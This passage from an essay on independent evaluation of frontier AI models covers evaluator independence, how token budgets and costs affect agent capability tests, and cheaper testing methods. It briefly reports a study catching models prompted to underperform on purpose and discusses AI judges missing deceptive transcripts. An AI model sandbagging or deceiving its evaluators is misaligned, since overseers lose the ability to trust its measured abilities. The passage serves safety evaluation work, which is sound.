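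Anthropic's choice raises a different problem, because it is paying Accenture directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard, however good Faculty's work may be.

Employees may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with external evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, their former colleagues could easily conclude that talking to evaluators is risky.

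Publication is the other point of conflict. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". But in early October both companies were seeking strict control over publications, two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports and would only remove confidential information.

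Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a contract can protect some of an evaluator's independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. If an employee says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

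These terms should make it harder to hide a bad result, though they cannot help with evidence that Apollo never sees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

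A public authority could set terms that a company cannot negotiate away. In June 2026, The Decoder reported that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the FAA can with aircraft (*Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). The later proposal from Altman and Brockman leaves open how anyone would enforce its thresholds and what role governments would play.

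## How much compute an adequate evaluation needs as models improve

Whether developers test for a fixed period, after a trigger or all year round, somebody has to decide how much compute each test gets. The FAA can set a fixed amount of testing, such as 150 hours of flying. An AI rule could likewise require, say, 50 million tokens per attempt. The first dispute is whether such a number would stay adequate for long.

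### Why an agent's score depends on its token budget

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, and each step uses tokens. When an attempt reaches its token budget, the tester stops it and records a failure, even if the agent was one step from the answer. A failure can therefore mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it ran out of tokens.

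Testers can separate the two with a capability curve, which shows the score at each token budget. They let each attempt run up to a high limit and record how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. Suppose two of ten attempts succeed within 1 million tokens, three more within 10 million, and one more at 40 million. Those ten attempts give a score of 20% at a budget of 1 million, 50% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

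If the curve of score against budget flattens early, a single score at a reasonable budget is enough, as METR (2026) notes in a review of ways to measure agents. If the curve keeps rising, a score means little unless the budget is reported with it. METR also cautions that a run with a large budget may not show how an agent would perform with a smaller one, because an agent that expects to have a week may plan differently from one that expects a day.

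A tester can also use the same number of tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones. According to Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, an agent tends to need a similar number of tokens each time it solves a given task. If a task usually takes about 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 2 million each will nearly all fail, while one attempt of 20 million would probably succeed. However, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, agents improve quickly at first and then more slowly, until starting again becomes a better use of tokens than continuing. An adequate budget therefore has to cover several long attempts.

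### Attempts of up to 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, a modest compute limit rarely changed an evaluation's result, because most agents got stuck early. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, checked whether this was still true. They published the results in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026).

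AISI and Irregular each ran some of their own private cybersecurity tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Because 50 million tokens do not fit in a model's context window, AISI gave the agents a tool that compacted their earlier work.

For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the agents succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed.

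The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time AISI doubled the token budget, so the last few points take far more tokens than the first few. For example, if each doubling adds 4 percentage points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 17 points, and adding another 17 would take 1 billion tokens.

The individual runs were still cheap, and the expense comes from running many tasks many times. At the 50-million limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 for its easier challenges, up to $20 for most of the hard ones and nearly $100 for a few.

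To choose a limit, Irregular proposes looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. The figure is very high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and falls as the budget grows. It rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a sensible guide to what an attack would cost, but a wealthy attacker might pay much more, so a test for severe risks should continue past the budget where that point occurs.

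The study covered only cybersecurity, and its samples were too small to give precise success rates. AISI also could not say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the tools around them.

### Two hours or fourteen

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported time horizons on narrow cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

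The token budget also affected how fast frontier models appeared to improve. Using the 2.5-million-token limit, AISI had earlier estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A government relying on the smaller budget would underestimate current models and overestimate the time left to prepare for the next ones.

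AISI explained, in a passage METR quotes, that it set the small limit because models otherwise succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. Calculating a horizon requires some tasks that the model fails, and AISI's suite had too few of them at large budgets. The 14-hour estimate therefore deserves more caution than the 2-hour one.

AISI then compared the tokens that agents needed with the time a skilled person would take. It used 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and for each one it took the cheapest success by any agent. The fitted relationship is a power law:

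tokens needed = constant × (human time)ᵃ, with a between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

If a task takes a person twice as long, an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Two estimates suggest that the true growth could be steeper. AISI also gives a rule of thumb in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. If an hour-long task takes 3 million tokens, an exponent of 1.0 implies that a 40-hour week's work takes 120 million, well short of billions. Using a different method, *Think Fast* (2026) found that a tenfold longer time horizon went with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens, an exponent of about 1.2.

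The fewest tokens a model has used to complete a task also understates how many it needs to complete the task reliably. In AISI's results, giving the best models 20 times as many tokens lengthened their horizon only sevenfold, because a model needs extra tokens to succeed 80% of the time and not just once. An evaluator who sets the token limit at that minimum will record many failures on tasks the model can do.

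### Where more compute made little difference

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, provide the fullest comparison across subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model attempted each of the 398 tasks ten times, for a total of 23,880 attempts. Five of the ten attempts included feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the other five did not. They also reused AISI's data from two cyber tests.

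They then measured how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published tests usually allow and their own, larger limit. The last column below shows each gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming that every doubling adds the same amount to the score.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
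| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little to gain on either software benchmark from budgets above the usual limits. That holds for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget rose only from 7.3 million tokens to 10 million, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

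On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. A model giving medical advice can't check its answers this way. A fixed budget could stay adequate for years on a test like this, and raising it would waste money.

Newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, but the effect was uneven, so better efficiency alone is unlikely to keep the necessary budget constant. Ruiloba Portilla similarly found that performance levelled off in every release period he studied, but at a larger token budget in the later ones.

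The study also provides a practical test of whether a budget is large enough. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if it is rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which they estimate from the last doubling. One doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase, so the last doubling must add less than about 0.3 points. An evaluation with 1,000 attempts and a limit of 50 million tokens therefore passes if no more than 3 attempts succeed between 25 million and 50 million tokens. A regulator could require this test without fixing a number of tokens, and the required budget would then rise as models improve.

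### How fast the budget would have to grow

Forecasting the budget requires the growth rate of time horizons as well as AISI's exponent. If horizons double every four months, the tasks at the edge of a model's ability become 2³ = 8 times as long in a year. Tokens per attempt then also grow 8-fold if the exponent is 1.0, or 8⁰·⁷ ≈ 4.3-fold if it is 0.7.

The four-month doubling time is an assumed round number, and published estimates are both longer and shorter. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) used about seven months, based on METR's work from early that year. AISI estimated 4.7 months at the small budget, and a trend 60% steeper would shorten that to about 2.9 months.

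| Doubling time of horizons | Growth in task length per year | Growth in tokens per attempt per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 2.3 to 3.3-fold |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 3.5 to 5.9-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 4.3 to 8-fold |
| 2.9 months | 17-fold | 7 to 17-fold |

Even the slowest of these would quickly overtake a fixed token limit. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years. On the four-month assumption, a limit that was just adequate after one review would be 18 to 64 times too small by the next.

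Task horizons may grow more slowly in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while work inside companies is much messier. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 14-hour horizon can do most 14-hour jobs. His argument applies less to cyberattacks, where an agent often gets a clear signal that it has broken in, as it does in a test.

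Growth may also be faster. METR spent August to October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and Anthropic withheld from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. If horizons doubled every two months instead of every four, evaluators would need after one year the budget they had forecast for year two. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

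### From $10,000 to $640,000

The cost of one evaluation can start from AISI's average of $10 a run. With 100 tasks and 10 attempts at each:

100 × 10 × $10 = $10,000

If token prices stay the same and horizons double every four months, the cost grows 4.3- to 8-fold a year, reaching $43,000 to $80,000 after one year and $184,000 to $640,000 after two. The limit for each attempt would rise over the two years from 50 million tokens to between 0.9 and 3.2 billion. AISI notes that a recent model has already used up to 1 billion tokens on a program in MirrorCode, which makes that range more plausible.

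The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The number of tasks and attempts stays the same, but evaluators keep replacing old tasks with longer ones.
- AISI's exponent, which it has measured only for cyber and software tasks, also holds for much longer tasks.
- The average cost of a run rises in line with the tokens needed. AISI's $10 includes runs that ended early, and harder tasks could leave more runs going to the limit.
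- Tokens are the only cost.

The last assumption is the easiest to fault, because a forecast based on tokens alone can miss most of an evaluation's cost. METR (2026) spent more than $10,000 on agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each agent had continuous access to powerful chips for its experiments, and in most runs the experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. METR thinks a better setup would have been much cheaper.

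Evaluators would also need longer tasks. If the best models can now handle 14-hour cyber tasks, a 64-fold increase would take them to tasks of about 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time human work. Someone would have to write 100 such tasks and measure how long each takes a person. Well before the two years are up, this could be harder than paying for tokens.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer frontier tests

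Assuming constant prices may seem too pessimistic, because AI is quickly getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs with historical prices from Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The estimate was 5.3-fold for a set of science questions and 11.7-fold for competition mathematics. For software engineering it was 4.7-fold, but the data were too sparse to rule out no fall at all.

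Over the same period, the cost of running the record-setting model through those benchmarks rose roughly 3- to 18-fold a year, though the range is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Both trends can hold at once. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls 10-fold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the best result costs 10 times as much as before.

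The second trend matters more for an evaluator because a safety test has to use the newest model at its full ability, while the falling price applies to the cheapest model that can match an old score. The 4.3 to 8-fold growth in the worked example falls within the 3 to 18-fold range, which is some reassurance that the estimate is not wildly wrong.

The table shows the cost of the $10,000 evaluation after two years if token prices change.

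| Price per token | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | $735,000 | $2,560,000 |
| Stays the same | $184,000 | $640,000 |
| Falls 30% a year | $90,000 | $314,000 |
| Falls to a fifth each year | $7,400 | $25,600 |
| Falls to a tenth each year | $1,800 | $6,400 |

The 30% row matches the yearly fall in hardware costs that Gundlach and colleagues used. The last two rows apply the 5- to 10-fold fall they measured directly to the price of a token, which is probably too optimistic because part of that fall came from models that needed fewer tokens or from switching to cheaper models. To keep the evaluation at $10,000, the price of the newest models' tokens would have to fall 4.3- to 8-fold every year.

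Falling prices also give evaluators a reason to test at budgets that few attackers could afford today. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, points out that once a frontier model has an ability, it soon becomes cheap to use. If an attack costs $600 in tokens now and the price falls 10-fold a year, it will cost $60 in a year and $6 in two. A test with a $10 limit would miss the attack now, even though many people could soon afford it.

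Total cost is proportional to the number of evaluations. A developer that tests three checkpoints of each of its five releases a year needs 15 evaluations, which cost $150,000 at today's prices. After two years, growth in task length multiplies that cost by 18 to 64, so the same schedule costs $2.8 million to $9.6 million at constant prices. If the developer also doubles its releases to ten a year, the range becomes $5.5 million to $19.2 million. Testing fewer checkpoints saves some money, but it cannot offset the growth in task length for long.

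### What agent benchmarks already cost

The costs of running public benchmarks provide a check on these figures. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL, 2025) reports each agent's cost alongside its accuracy. Its organisers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of published evaluation costs. That is under $2 a run, much less than AISI paid for its long cyber tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the total at about $46,000 after HAL had added more runs. It also reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent through the benchmarks it selected.

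Some evaluations cost much more than average. Running one agent once through GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, can cost $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, more than a tenth of which pays for another model to grade the work.

Models that cost more to run do not always score higher. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of 555 office tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 83.6% for about $16, while Claude Opus 5 scored 82.7% for $191 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 80.7% for under $5. The cheaper models are the obvious choice for a customer, but a safety evaluator still has to test Claude Opus 5 because it might be the most dangerous of the three on harder tasks.

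Most of these costs cover only one attempt per task. Repeating HAL's full set eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, but single attempts are a poor measure of reliability. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that succeeded in 60% of single attempts completed only 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, that figure would have been about 2% (0.6⁸). So the agent could do some tasks reliably and others only occasionally, which matters when judging whether it could carry out a long attack.

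HAL paused tests of new models to work on reliability. By October 2026, HAL's data covered 29,923 runs and 54 models, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, tooling and benchmark were still missing because agent evaluations are expensive.

### Affordable for developers, difficult for outsiders

The cost survey estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million, and some of the newest models may have cost more. A $10,000 evaluation is 0.01% to 0.02% of that range. Even after two years of growth at constant prices, testing three checkpoints of one release would cost $0.6 million to $1.9 million, or roughly 0.6% to 4% of the training budget. A developer can hardly claim that it can't afford such a test, although it may be reluctant to spare the chips.

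If the growth continued for four years, a single evaluation would cost between $3.4 million and $41 million, and the claim would become more plausible. Few trends in AI have been steady enough to justify a forecast that far ahead, but the range shows how strongly the cost depends on the exponent.

The increase would strain external evaluators' budgets much sooner. An evaluator with $1 million a year for compute can now pay for 100 evaluations, enough to test each of the roughly 19 yearly advances by the five leading developers five times. In two years, at constant prices, the same budget would pay for five evaluations with an exponent of 0.7, or just one with an exponent of 1.0. Testing all 19 once would then cost $3.5 million to $12 million for cyber tasks alone. Unless its funding grew as fast as the cost, the evaluator would have to choose which models to leave out or find cheaper methods,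 such as stopping each test once the result is precise enough.

The easiest way to save compute is to drop the longest task, but this is risky because that task is the most likely to show that a model has become dangerous. If compute rises in proportion to task length, a test with one task each of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours uses 52% of its compute on the 16-hour task, so dropping that task alone cuts the total by just over half.

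Bova simulated this kind of cut by testing imaginary models every three months from 2025 to 2030 and recording when each evaluator would notice that a model could handle tasks about two weeks long. Evaluators who relied on a total score weighted towards harder tasks noticed late when their budgets were tight, and some never noticed. Those who fitted a curve relating success to task length still noticed at about the right time, because they could extend the curve to tasks they had not run. The simulation favours this method because the imaginary models followed the same kind of curve that the evaluators fitted. A real model could depart from the curve, either by doing well on every task up to four hours and then failing at eight because it loses track of its work, or by succeeding at far longer tasks than the curve predicts.

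## Whether cheaper tests can replace expensive ones

At constant token prices, growth in task length would make a $10,000 evaluation 18 to 64 times as expensive in two years. Evaluators could avoid much of that increase if a cheap test gave the same result as an expensive one. Researchers have cut the cost of some benchmarks a hundredfold, but mostly to rank models, which is easier than deciding whether one is safe to release.

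### Choosing the most informative questions

Many questions in a large benchmark add little because nearly every model gets them right, or nearly every model gets them wrong. Item response theory, a method from human exams such as the GRE, helps testers find the useful ones. It places each model's ability θ and each question's difficulty b on the same scale. In the simplest version:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

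In the simplest version of item response theory, a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Fuller versions add a measure of how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses a version for coding agents that also accounts for lucky guesses and for tasks that even the best agents sometimes fail.

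Suppose a new model is equally likely to be weak (θ = −1) or strong (θ = 1). On a question of difficulty 0, a weak model succeeds 27% of the time and a strong one 73%. One correct answer therefore raises the probability that the model is strong from 50% to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%. On a very easy question (difficulty −4), the success rates are 95% and 99%, so a correct answer raises the probability only to 51%. The tester would need 72 correct answers in a row on such questions to reach the same 95%.

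An adaptive test picks each question to suit the current estimate of the model's ability. The tester then uses a formula to predict the model's answers to the questions it wasn't given, and adds up these predictions to estimate the full score.

Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. With little loss of accuracy, 75 questions were enough to measure how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. On several individual benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions recovered most of the model ranking and cut the cost by 97% to 99%, so a developer could repeat such tests on every checkpoint.

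The same method can expose a model that hides its abilities, because failing easy questions while passing hard ones is suspicious. Rivera and colleagues caught 90% of the runs in which a model underperformed on selected categories, and wrongly flagged 10% of honest runs. But they had prompted the models to underperform, and a model trained to do so would probably be harder to catch. They also warn that the questions will need to be recalibrated for future models.

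### Why the saving shrinks for agents

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* compares how much compute can be saved on different kinds of tests. On HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests, researchers got nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less compute. For agent tests, the survey reports a reduction of 2 to 3.5 times. It reports no general way to save compute on tests in which the agent has to train a model.

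Much of the difference comes from benchmark size. A random sample of 100 questions gives a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, whether the benchmark has 200 questions or 14,000. Using that sample cuts the number of questions by a factor of 140 on the large benchmark but only 2 on the small one. Agent benchmarks usually have dozens or hundreds of tasks, so sampling can't shorten them as much.

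Each task also takes a long time to run, and the result can vary between runs, so the tester has to repeat it. Tests of agents that operate a computer also need virtual machines, as *cua-speedrun* (2026) points out. Choosing tasks well does not reduce the time or compute each one takes.

The survey's figure for agents comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. Its author, Franck Ndzomga, kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which would reduce the time and compute needed by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3 if the remaining tasks required an average amount of each. The saving would be smaller if the remaining tasks were longer than average.

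Two later studies predicted both the scores and the ranking of agents. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, tested a data-analysis agent at Meta on a 519-question benchmark that takes about three hours to run. Their estimates from 200 adaptively chosen questions missed the full score by an average of 1.03 percentage points. Estimates from 200 random questions missed it by only 1.79 points, so most of the accuracy came from the sample size. They also had 574 earlier runs of one gradually changing product, far more history than a new frontier model has.

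Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, estimated agents' full benchmark scores from only 20 adaptively chosen tasks. The average error was 3.4 points on a 500-task coding benchmark and 3.7 on an 89-task command-line benchmark. They combined item response theory with AI-written summaries of what each agent did. The summaries made almost no difference with 20 tasks, but they helped a lot with one. On the coding benchmark, they cut the average error with a single random task from 12.7 points to 8.1. Guessing the average score of earlier systems gave an error of 13.9.

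These savings depend on existing test results from 107 and 65 systems. Johnson and Helm left out the target's own model family when making each prediction, but other families could still include stronger systems, whereas a new frontier model may be stronger than every system in the reference set. Item response theory also assumes that a stronger model is more likely to succeed on every task, but AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

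Building a reference set costs money as well. *Scales++* (2025) gives a formula for the total cost of testing m models:

total cost = k × m + ℓ × N

Here k is the number of questions each model answers, N is the size of the benchmark, and ℓ is the upfront work per question. Running 10 older agents on all 100 tasks of a new test takes 1,000 runs upfront. Each later model needs 20 runs instead of 100, so the total savings first exceed the upfront runs at the thirteenth model. A developer with five releases a year would take more than two and a half years to release that many models, and the tasks might be too easy by then. An evaluator that tests all 19 yearly advances of the five leading developers would reach the thirteenth in about eight months.

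### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Customers often only need to know which model is better. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on a full test, and a short test predicts scores of 10%, 20% and 30%. The short test ranks the models correctly, but if the danger threshold is 50%, it misses the one model above it.

Ndzomga found this weakness in real data. When he predicted results for agents with unfamiliar tooling, the best methods still put about 90% of pairs in the right order, but they explained 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90% in the easiest comparison. He says the method is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability, and that a large jump in capability calls for a full run.

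His filter also removes the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve. This improves a ranking, because tasks that every agent fails don't help distinguish between agents. For a safety evaluator, however, the most important result may be that a new model solves a task that no earlier model could. If a new model can solve four of ten such tasks, evaluators won't learn this from a test that leaves out all ten.

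Even a method that predicts scores needs a wide margin. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 3.5 points means about one estimate in twenty is wrong by more than 8.6 points. A model with an estimated score of 55% would then have about a one-in-eight chance of actually scoring above a 60% threshold.

### Running cheap screens first

A tester can use an imprecise test to decide which models to test more thoroughly. Flash-HELM, a staged version of HELM, runs low-compute tests on every model and saves the compute-heavy ones for the top-ranked models. In a safety evaluation, every model near a danger threshold should get the compute-heavy tests, whatever its rank.

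The screen's error determines how close to the threshold a score must be to require the full test. With the same average error of 3.5 points, a model that truly scores 60% would appear to score below 50% about 1% of the time. A developer that accepts this risk has to run the full test on every model that scores above 50% on the screen. Halving the error would allow a cut-off of 55% at the same risk.

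If a developer screens 12 models on 20 of 100 tasks and 4 of them need the other 80, it does 560 task runs instead of 1,200, or about 2.1 times fewer. If all 12 models are near the threshold, screening saves nothing. Staged testing is therefore most useful for small or specialised models and early checkpoints, and least useful for a developer's strongest new model.

Testers can also stop an evaluation early, but this saves more attempts with dangerous models than with safe ones. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, a tester who stops at the first success needs between three and four attempts on average. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 10%, the tester still needs about 30 failures in a row.

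### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

A capability curve built from finished runs shows how an agent would have done with fewer tokens, but predicting how it would do with more is much harder. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of cybersecurity agents, one DeepSeek model seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. But its runs had a low limit, so its performance with a much larger budget remains unknown.

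Scores at small token budgets can be used to forecast scores at larger ones, but the forecast may be too high or too low. If an agent scores 20% with 1 million tokens and 30% with 10 million, adding another 10 points for the next tenfold increase predicts 40% with 100 million. *When Agents Slow Down* suggests that this could be too high, because the gain from each tenfold increase shrank at the largest budgets it tested. Using an older model's curve to forecast a newer model's score can give a result that is too low. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

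Sometimes there is no curve to extend. If a task takes at least 30 million tokens, every attempt with 5 million fails.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way around a similar problem with small models that score almost zero. They showed each model part of a worked solution and measured how its accuracy rose as they revealed more. More help had a similar effect to more training compute. If seeing half the solution is worth 100 times as much compute, for example, a small model with half the solution gives some idea of how a model with 100 times its compute would do alone. The researchers fitted one formula to all the small models and all the levels of help, and used it to predict the large model's accuracy without any.

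Across tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, this cut the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, a forecast from models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute came within 3 points of the largest model's actual score of 25.9%, while a conventional forecast from the same models was off by 13 points.

These forecasts use small models to predict how large ones will perform, but an evaluator needs to predict performance at a large token budget from results at a small one. A comparable test might start an agent halfway through a simulated attack, with the early steps already done. The researchers expect hints to help with long agent tasks, but they tested only questions with written answers. Near a threshold, a forecast with a typical error of 4.3 points would still be too inaccurate to replace the full run.

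AISI is developing its own forecasts of high-budget results, but in July 2026 it still listed whether such forecasts are feasible as an open question. It is also trying to define minimum informative budgets, meaning the smallest budget at which extra compute no longer brings harder tasks within a model's reach. Testers who spend less than this may underestimate the model, and spending far more wastes money.

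On HealthBench, where scores level off within 16,000 tokens, setting the limit there could reduce the token budget by a factor of 625 from the 10 million that McFadyen and colleagues allowed. But all ten models they examined on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the minimum budget needed for scores to level off on those tasks is higher than any they tried. Evaluators would also need to recheck this minimum for each new generation of models, since newer models can use more compute productively.

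### Letting AI systems do the work

AI systems can take over some of the reading and marking. OpenAI's automated test suite and Anthropic's automated check for misaligned behaviour already save staff time. McFadyen and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to mark answers on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. They also used an AI judge to stop an attempt once the model had given at least three equivalent answers in a row. When models got no feedback on their answers, this rule ended 92% to 100% of attempts on four of the five main benchmarks. On TerminalBench, which has longer command-line tasks, about a third of attempts continued until the tokens ran out.

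An AI judge can be expensive. In PaperBench, marking one attempt to reproduce a research paper costs $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini and about $830 with its larger o1. For all 20 papers, that is $1,320 or $16,600. The o1 total is about twice what the agent's own work costs.

People still have to design the tasks, run any trials with human participants and check that the marking makes sense. Running a test faster does not correct faulty marking. In the original version of one τ-bench test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

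Judging a model with a similar model carries a further risk, because models with similar training may share blind spots. If two judges each miss 20% of deceptive transcripts and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4%, but if they have exactly the same blind spots, they still miss 20%. In the AISI study, GPT-4o-mini marked answers from three other OpenAI models. This doesn't show that it favoured them, but a safety evaluator would do better to add a judge from another developer.

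Software can sometimes replace the judge, for example by checking whether an agent has captured a secret file. For deception, human checks are the best safeguard. If people read a random sample of 150 transcripts that the judge cleared and find no deception, they can be 95% confident that the judge missed it in less than about 2% of the transcripts it cleared. At 20 minutes per transcript, this takes 50 hours, so automation reduces the need for skilled staff but doesn't remove it.

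### Sharing one expensive run

Developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same test on the same model. The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project provides a common format for results. It includes tools that convert records from popular testing software and check that they are complete. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection. If four organisations would each have spent $10,000 on the same test, sharing one run saves $30,000.

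The survey of evaluation costs, which promotes the project, claims that using each expensive result twice would save more money overall than all the compression methods combined, but it gives no supporting calculation. For any one test, using a result twice halves the cost, which is no better than Ndzomga's filter. Detailed records also make the other methods possible. Ndzomga could study agents only because two leaderboards had published results for every task, and most benchmarks don't publish these.

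Sharing test records is less useful before a release. Somebody has to test the new model first, and public records of a dangerous-capability test could reveal the answers to later models or useful methods to attackers. A small group of government institutes and approved evaluators could share these records privately, but they should still repeat some tests independently so that they don't all rely on one team's mistake.

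Outside evaluators may also have trouble using the records. Johnson and Helm had planned to compare several AI systems as summarisers, but one provider banned their account, accusing them of trying to copy its models' reasoning. Evaluators who work this way should get the provider's permission first.

### How much a developer can save before release

Most of these methods reduce the cost of testing once, but that cost keeps growing. If the compute needed for an adequate test grows 4.3- to 8-fold a year, even a 3.5-fold reduction offsets only about seven to ten months of growth.

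For the release decision, a developer can safely use short adaptive tests of refusals and similar behaviour, provided it recalibrates them for new models. It can replay finished runs at lower budgets, stop a test once the model has clearly shown a dangerous ability, and use AI judges for the first reading. It can also use a screening test to identify weaker models and skip the full test for them. The developer still has to give the strongest new model several long attempts at the hardest tasks, and these attempts are the fastest-growing part of the budget.

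## What evaluators can find in days, weeks and months

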